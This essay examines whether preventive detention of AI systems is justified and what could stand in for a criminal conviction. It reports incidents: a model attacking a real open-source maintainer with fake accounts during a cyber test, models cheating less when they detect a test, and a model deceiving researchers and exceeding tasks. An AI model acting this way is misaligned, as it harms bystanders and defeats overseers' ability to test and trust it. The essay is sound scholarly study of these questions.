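The amount of harm at stake may be a better reason to treat the robot differently from the neighbour. The neighbour might rob a shop, while a very capable AI system might kill thousands of people. Most people who believe in rights accept that preventing a sufficiently bad disaster can justify infringing them. Duff leaves room for emergency detention, but by his reasoning the state would owe the robot an explanation, compensation and the mildest conditions that would work, because it would be treating an innocent agent unjustly for the sake of everyone else.

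The company might instead appeal to Walen's duty to restrict oneself. A woman who has been near someone with a deadly infection may feel well, but only a test can show whether she is a carrier, so she ought to stay at home until she has the result. A new AI system may be in a similar position, because if its training went wrong, it might sincerely but mistakenly believe that its values are good. It may therefore have a duty to accept restrictions until people have better ways of checking its values.

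Anthropic asks for something like this in the constitution it published in January 2026, which sets out how its Claude models should behave. Fortune (2026) reported that the constitution puts safety first, which means making sure that humans can oversee AI during what Anthropic regards as a critical phase of development. The constitution treats Claude's possible consciousness and moral status as open questions. An analysis in Lawfare also lists broad safety as the first of the constitution's core values. Claude is not supposed to undermine legitimate decisions to shut it down, withdraw it from use or train a new model. It should accept these decisions even if its values are good, because the rule does not depend on a finding that they are bad.

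The comparison with infection is only partly convincing for a system that controls its own conduct. The woman may infect people without choosing to. If the worry is that the system has a hidden flaw that could take over its behaviour in circumstances it cannot foresee, it too might harm people without really choosing to, and it should accept confinement until someone has ruled the flaw out. But if the worry is that it has bad aims and will deliberately act on them, it is more like the neighbour. It can refrain from sabotage and has a duty to do so, but it has no duty to stay confined in case it fails to refrain.

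The company also chose to create the system, whereas nobody chose to infect the woman. Lawfare describes Anthropic's reasoning as a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-focused companies should be among those leading its development. This may be a good reason to build such systems, but it is based on people's interests, not the system's. A system that is confined for years as a result could fairly ask what the company did for it in return.

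### Whether never being released is detention

One objection to the third premise is that detention takes away a freedom someone had, and a new system has never been free. The company made the system on its own computers and has not let it out.

Never having been free does not seem to matter much for a being that has a claim to liberty. Suppose a girl born and raised inside a walled compound asks to leave on her eighteenth birthday, and her guardians refuse because they think she may turn to crime. They are detaining her, even though she has never been outside. Alexander and Simon make a related point when they say that states recognise natural persons rather than create them. On that view, an accountable system would have its basic rights because of what it is, from the moment it became that kind of being. They also cite Schwitzgebel, who rejects the idea that a created being owes its creator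 so much that the creator may end its existence at will. It is hard to see why creating someone should entitle you to keep them locked up if it does not entitle you to destroy them.

A better version of the objection is that releasing an AI system may require giving it support. The girl needs only an open gate, but an AI system without a body needs computers and electricity, which belong to someone. Her claim that other people should not hold her does not obviously include a claim that they should support her. Alexander and Simon mention, without endorsing, the idea that AI persons might have a right to the energy they need. A company that declines to sell access to its system, or to pay for running it day and night, is therefore not necessarily detaining it. But if a university offers to run the system at its own expense, with a normal connection to the outside world, and the company refuses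 because it fears what the system would do, the company is detaining the system and no longer just withholding help.

Eight weeks of testing would be short-term confinement by Walen's six-month standard, and the company could justify it by weighing the benefits against the burden. But six months may be a poor measure for AI systems. Salib and Goldstein imagine future systems that think enormously faster than people. A few weeks of running in isolation might be a very long time for such a system, while six months might be no time at all for a stored one.

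A company or a state could try to avoid the charge of distrust by treating every new system alike. Suppose the law required all of them to spend four months in isolated testing. Like airport security, this would single nobody out. Learner drivers in Britain must have a qualified driver beside them, and they have no reason to feel insulted, because the rule applies to them because they haven't yet shown they can drive safely, not because of anything they have done. Duff uses this example when he discusses offenders, but it fits newcomers better. The law could likewise require each AI system to undergo the tests just because it is new.

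The rule would still be much more burdensome than the one for learner drivers, which restricts them only while they drive. It would also apply only to AI systems, so someone could object that it does single out a group. One answer is that humans are supervised too, for about eighteen years before they have an adult's freedom, and by then the people around them know a good deal about them. An AI system can have an adult's abilities from the start without having had a childhood. Supervising every new system for a period would make up for this without implying that any of them is likely to commit a crime.

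The tests also raise a moral problem. *The Full Rights Dilemma* notes that if AI systems had full rights, even testing how one responds to invented situations might violate those rights. The system might believe that the hospital in the test was real. If the law requires such tests, it should not allow more deception or distress than they need.

A universal rule of this kind can justify the testing, but not what happens to the company's system afterwards. At the end of the four months, all the systems are free to leave except the one with the 40 per cent score. The company is treating it differently because of a forecast, so Duff's objection to detaining people above a certain risk score applies. The case would be different if what the system did during the tests could count against it in the way that a crime does.

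### A newcomer with no record and no country

Whether the robot is entitled to the presumption depends on the basis for the presumption, which could be agency, membership of a community or the usefulness of mutual trust.

The best argument for giving a robot the immunity is its agency. Walen thinks the presumption comes with the capacity to choose and to answer for one's choices. If so, a robot with that capacity should hold the presumption from its first day, even though it has no record.

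Membership in a political community is a less promising basis for the immunity. Duff acknowledges that his theory of civic trust starts from the Anglo-American legal tradition and a familiar kind of republican politics, and it covers foreigners only as guests. The robot is not a citizen, and it is an odd sort of guest because it has no home country and most of the people it would live among never invited it. They might say they are free to turn it away.

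But a state that turns a foreigner away at the border usually leaves him free to go elsewhere. The robot has nowhere else to go, so refusing to admit it means keeping it confined or switched off. The man in *NZYQ* was in a similar position, and the High Court of Australia did not accept keeping him apart from the community as a legitimate purpose for detention. A political community that allows companies to build accountable agents within its borders is partly responsible for their presence. If it does not want to live with them, it should stop the companies from building them.

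The immunity's usefulness is the weakest reason for extending it to the robot. Checking AI systems may take much less work than checking everyone's character, since a company can test one model and learn something about a million copies of it. Long experience also shows that most people obey the law, but nobody has comparable experience with a new kind of AI system.

Giving such systems a protected status early may still have some practical value. Alexander and Simon think an advanced system may be less willing to cooperate if people treat it as an object they can delete at will. They compare switching off a hostile system to clearing a minefield in a hailstorm, and say most security professionals would rather bring in a suspect who comes quietly. This is a reason to promise the robot a fair hearing and safe storage, since both would make being switched off easier for it to accept, but it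 is only a weak reason to let the robot go free with a 40 per cent score.

A person who thinks the presumption is justified only by its usefulness can therefore require new AI systems to earn it. Someone who bases the presumption on agency cannot require this of an accountable system, and must be willing to release the robot without knowing whether most robots of its kind will obey the law.

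## What could stand in for a conviction in an AI system

If lawmakers accept that the robot has the immunity to preventive detention, they need to give it some way to lose that immunity, as a human can. No published work applies the conviction condition to AI systems, so any substitute has to be worked out from what a conviction does in the human case.

The robber's conviction supplied several things that made it fairer to take away his immunity:

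- a public rule that he could have known in advance and obeyed;
- a culpable act;
- proof of that act to a high standard;
- a chance for him to answer the accusation;
- a decision by someone with no stake in the result.

To show that an act was culpable, prosecutors generally have to prove both a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind, such as intent, as an introduction to criminal law in Just Security explains. A forecast such as the robot's 40 per cent score establishes neither, however carefully experts arrive at it, because it doesn't describe anything the robot has done.

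### Whether a court could convict an AI system

The most obvious substitute would be a real conviction. *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) sets out three ways of assigning guilt when an AI system does something criminal. A person who uses the system to commit a crime could be guilty, as if he had used a small child to deliver drugs. A programmer or user could be guilty because the crime was a natural and probable consequence of what they did. Or the system itself could be guilty. Only the system's own guilt could remove its immunity.

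In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) examine direct guilt at length. They begin with Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which a program had $100 in bitcoin to spend online each week. The program bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and the Swiss police seized it but later returned it to its creators. The hardest cases for the law are those in which no person is to blame. Abbott and Sarch imagine a program that buys class materials for Harvard students and learns, in a way nobody could have foreseen, to order radioactive material. Students die even though the programmers took reasonable care.

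The main objection to convicting such a program is that it has no guilty mind. Abbott and Sarch consider three replies, two of which would be unfair to the robot. A court could attribute the developers' state of mind to the system, as courts attribute employees' states of mind to a corporation, but the robot would then lose its liberty because of the developers' fault. Or a legislature could create offences that need no guilty mind. Abbott and Sarch think this would be less unjust for AI than for people, because it is not obvious that AI has a right against being punished more than it deserves. They add that this would change if AI systems were conscious or had interests that matter morally, and the robot is conscious.

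The remaining reply is more promising. On a common theory, a person is criminally culpable if his conduct shows too little regard for interests that the law protects. A court could apply the same test to an AI system. To decide whether the system intended a harm, the court would ask whether it watched for ways to make the harm more likely and adjusted its behaviour accordingly. To decide whether the system knew a fact, the court would ask whether it would confirm the fact if questioned and change its plans on learning that the fact was false.

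This is close to Walen's idea that a serious offender shows disrespect for the law. But Abbott and Sarch describe legal culpability, which they distinguish from moral blame, and a corporation can have it too. Walen's offender loses a moral protection, so treating the robot as guilty for legal convenience would not be enough. The court would also have to find that the robot could have understood the reasons against what it did and acted on them.

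Abbott and Sarch conclude that punishing AI is coherent in theory but not justified. AI systems would need legal personality before prosecutors could charge them, and granting it might lead to further rights. Modest changes to the criminal law for people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would bring much the same benefits with fewer drawbacks. This argument assumes that AI systems are not conscious. If an AI system already has a moral claim to liberty, a trial also protects it, and denying it one is no longer the cautious choice.

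Most newer work also keeps responsibility with people. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that the law can take account of what AI agents do without granting them personhood or moral standing. According to the law firm Jones Walker, their argument relies on the fact that courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. *Operational Agency* (2026) warns that blame may fall on whichever person is nearest. After an Uber test vehicle killed someone in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver instead. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) expects harm to become harder to trace to a person as AI agents become more autonomous.

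*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that if a court punishes one AI agent, someone can start a new instance under a new identity to commit the same crime. The robot avoids this problem because it has a single body and no backup. *Law-Following AI* proposes placing legal duties directly on AI agents. This would give them public rules to obey, but it would not by itself establish who had broken them.

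### Three kinds of record

Until courts can try AI systems, the evidence against one will come from tests, training or its behaviour in use. The table rates each source by how well it provides what a conviction would.

| What a conviction supplies | Misconduct in a simulated test | Conduct during training | Harm in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public rule known in advance | Only if someone has published the rule and the system knows it | Weak, because the system is still learning the rules | Yes, if the law gives AI systems duties |
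| A culpable act | Only if the system thought the harm could be real | Doubtful, because its values are still changing | Yes, if it understood what it was doing |
| Proof to a high standard | Strong on what it did, weak on what it believed | Strong on what it did, weak on what it believed | Strong if there are good records |
| A chance to answer | Possible | Difficult, because later training changes the system | Possible |
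| An impartial decision | Only if outsiders judge it | Only if outsiders see the records | Possible in an ordinary court |

Misconduct in a test can be culpable even if nobody was ever in danger. A man who sells drugs to an undercover police officer has made a criminal choice, although the drugs will never reach a user. If an AI system tries to disable a simulated hospital that it thinks is real, it has chosen to endanger patients. If it thinks the hospital is fictional, it is more like someone playing a violent video game. Its culpability therefore depends heavily on what it believed, which a recent case shows can be hard to establish.

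### A model that targeted real people during a test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave AI agents a security challenge on a simulated network and deliberately left them connected to the internet. According to its *Incident Report* of August 2026, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's model Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. In the most serious run, the model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI stopped all the runs and tightened its controls on internet access.

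In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* alongside a technical study by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character, which looks like an honest mistake about the facts. To test this, the researchers recreated the moment just before the attempt in a simulation with no internet connection. They added statements to the model's summary of its earlier work indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

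When the researchers asked the model directly after about four such statements, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it kept attacking in every sample, even with 16 statements. When the researchers also told it explicitly not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. Its reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often bad, and all the clearly invalid reasons that the researchers catalogued favoured continuing. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning".

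A human defendant who reasoned like this would have a weak excuse. Abbott and Sarch mention a doctrine under which a court may treat an organisation as if it knew facts that it culpably avoided learning, and a court could extend it to AI. But the researchers who studied the model admit that they relied heavily on its written reasoning and its answers to questions, and that it is unclear how to verify either.

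The investigation has some features of a verdict. It concerns a particular act with real targets, and its evidence is in one way better than any criminal court's, because the researchers put Mythos 5 back in the same situation 225 times, which no court can do with a defendant. However, repeating the situation mainly shows what the model tends to do, which is closer to a forecast than to proof of what it understood on one occasion in July.

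Other features of a trial are missing. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to stay off the open internet, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. In some runs, a faulty prompt made it seem that no permitted solution existed. Nobody spoke for the model, and its answers were treated as data rather than as a defence. AISI had also designed the test, and it accepted that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour. It was sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for a separate review. The investigation therefore resembles an accident inquiry more than a trial. This is reasonable, since AISI wanted to learn what had gone wrong rather than judge whether the model deserved to lose anything.

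An earlier set of incidents shows why honest mistakes must be taken into account. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which a partner told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they gained access to other organisations' real systems. A person given the same false assurance would have a good defence, at least until he saw evidence that it was false.

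### Systems that can recognise a test

Tests can also make a dangerous system look safe. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task measured agents' behaviour. For the previous version, the same line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls these results very tentative. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that in 43 per cent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for the related Mythos 5.2, a judge found that awareness of being tested had shaped something the model did.

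Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe. Bad behaviour is more informative, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat it as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. That advice is good for predicting harm but would be a poor rule for a court, because a system that really took the test to be a game may have done nothing wrong.

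A public rule could narrow this gap. Anthropic's constitution encourages Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it, and to act as if the consequences may be real. A system that understands such a rule has less excuse for sabotaging a hospital that it only suspects is fictional.

### Training and real use

Conduct during training is a worse substitute. Criminal law excuses young children because their ability to reason about their actions is still developing, and a system in training is in a similar position. The developer is also partly responsible for the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training may have favoured models that reach convenient conclusions when doing so helps complete a task, though they describe their evidence as indirect. If they are right, it would be unfair for a developer to reward this habit and then use it as grounds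 for confinement.

Developers have detailed records of training. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from training, for incidents like the four it had already found, and found no others as serious. Courts have no comparably detailed record of an offender's childhood. Training records can help explain later misconduct or show that it was part of a pattern. But further training is meant to change how the system behaves, so by the time anyone judges an act from early training, the system that committed it may effectively no longer exist.

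Harm in real use is the best substitute, since the victims are real, ordinary laws apply, and nobody has staged the situation. Someone would still have to show that the system understood what it was doing, and the law would have to give it duties and a hearing. A legislature could create a tribunal with independent judges, an advocate for the system and the criminal standard of proof. A finding by that tribunal that a system had deliberately tried to sabotage a hospital would supply most of what a conviction does, even if the attempt failed. The disadvantage of relying on real use is that someone may have to be hurt before there is a case to hear.

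### A model that stayed on the shelf

In practice, companies do not wait for that. OpenAI had planned to launch its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but on 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

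This decision was a forecast based on conduct. OpenAI had to judge only how the model was likely to behave with customers, not whether any particular deception was culpable, and it applied its own standard to its own product. A careful company should do that with a product. But if GPT-6.1 Astra were an accountable moral patient, the tests would not justify keeping it confined permanently, because no independent party had found it guilty of anything.

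### The cost of waiting for a first offence

The expected harm from waiting for a first crime depends on how bad that crime may be. Suppose a man has a 30 per cent chance of seriously harming one person, so the expected number of victims is 0.3. Suppose an AI system has only a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, but the disaster would kill 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 1,000, or 10, about 33 times as high. Even if the chance of disaster were only 0.03 per cent, the expected number of deaths would equal the man's 0.3 victims.

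If the state detained 100 such systems, about 99 would have harmed nobody, compared with about 70 of 100 such men, so each system has an even stronger complaint than each man. But detaining the men prevents harm to 30 people, with about 2.3 mistaken detentions per victim, while detaining the systems prevents 1,000 deaths, with about 0.1 per victim. The case for detaining the systems is therefore much stronger if only consequences count, but weaker if the state needs a justification it can give to each detained individual.

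These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain. Forecasts about people can draw on the records of many similar people, but a new AI system may be the first of its kind. If it caused no disaster in 300 independent tests, each faithfully representing its whole time in use, its developers could be about 95 per cent confident that its risk of causing one in use was below 1 per cent. They would need about 10,000 such tests to be equally confident that the risk was below 0.03 per cent. Even a system that passed them all could be dangerous if it behaves better when it recognises a test.

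### Before the first offence

A state could keep the conviction condition for accountable AI systems and accept the risk, as it does with the robber's neighbour. It could protect likely targets instead, for instance by making hospital networks harder to attack. Ordinary precautions worked in the AISI case, although AISI warned that in several instances the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The objection is that the potential victims have not agreed to bear the risk, which grows with the number of systems. If 100 systems each have an independent 1 per cent chance of killing 1,000 people, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will do so, and any conviction would come only after those deaths.

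Another possibility is to drop the condition when the potential harm is extreme. But expected harm alone would not set a clear limit on detention. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is one expected death, more than three times the figure for the violent man, and almost any capable system might pose a danger with a probability that small. The exception would therefore need a minimum probability as well as a minimum number of deaths, and officials could easily exaggerate their estimates of both. The exception would also have to cover human beings. If a virologist had a 1 per cent chance of deliberately starting an epidemic that killed 1,000 people, the same calculation would justify locking her up.

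Most states would probably control the virologist's access to dangerous germs before they considered detaining her. An AI system could also begin with limited access and receive more in stages. Companies already restrict some models. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, for defensive security work, while the related Fable 5 is generally available with additional safety filters. These restrictions are meant to prevent misuse, and a system's good behaviour doesn't lift them, but similar controls could limit what a new system can do. If the robot's first job gave it no way to kill more than ten people, a 1 per cent chance of the worst outcome would mean 0.1 expected deaths, fewer than the violent man's 0.3 expected victims.

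Staged release is the most attractive of these options because it limits the damage without requiring a better forecast. But it restricts systems that have done nothing wrong, and if a risk score decides who moves to the next stage, a system with a bad score could stay at the first stage forever, which would in effect be preventive detention. To avoid this, the law could fix the length of each stage in advance and let every system move on unless an independent tribunal found that it had misbehaved. Misconduct in a test might be enough to delay the next stage, since a delay is a much smaller loss than long confinement. Removing the immunity altogether should require a deliberate and serious offence, or an attempt at one, outside a simulation.

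A patient and dangerous system could still behave well until it reached the final stage. If its overseers thought there was a 1 per cent chance that it would then kill 1,000 people, the state would again have to choose between accepting that risk and confining a system that had never been found guilty of anything.
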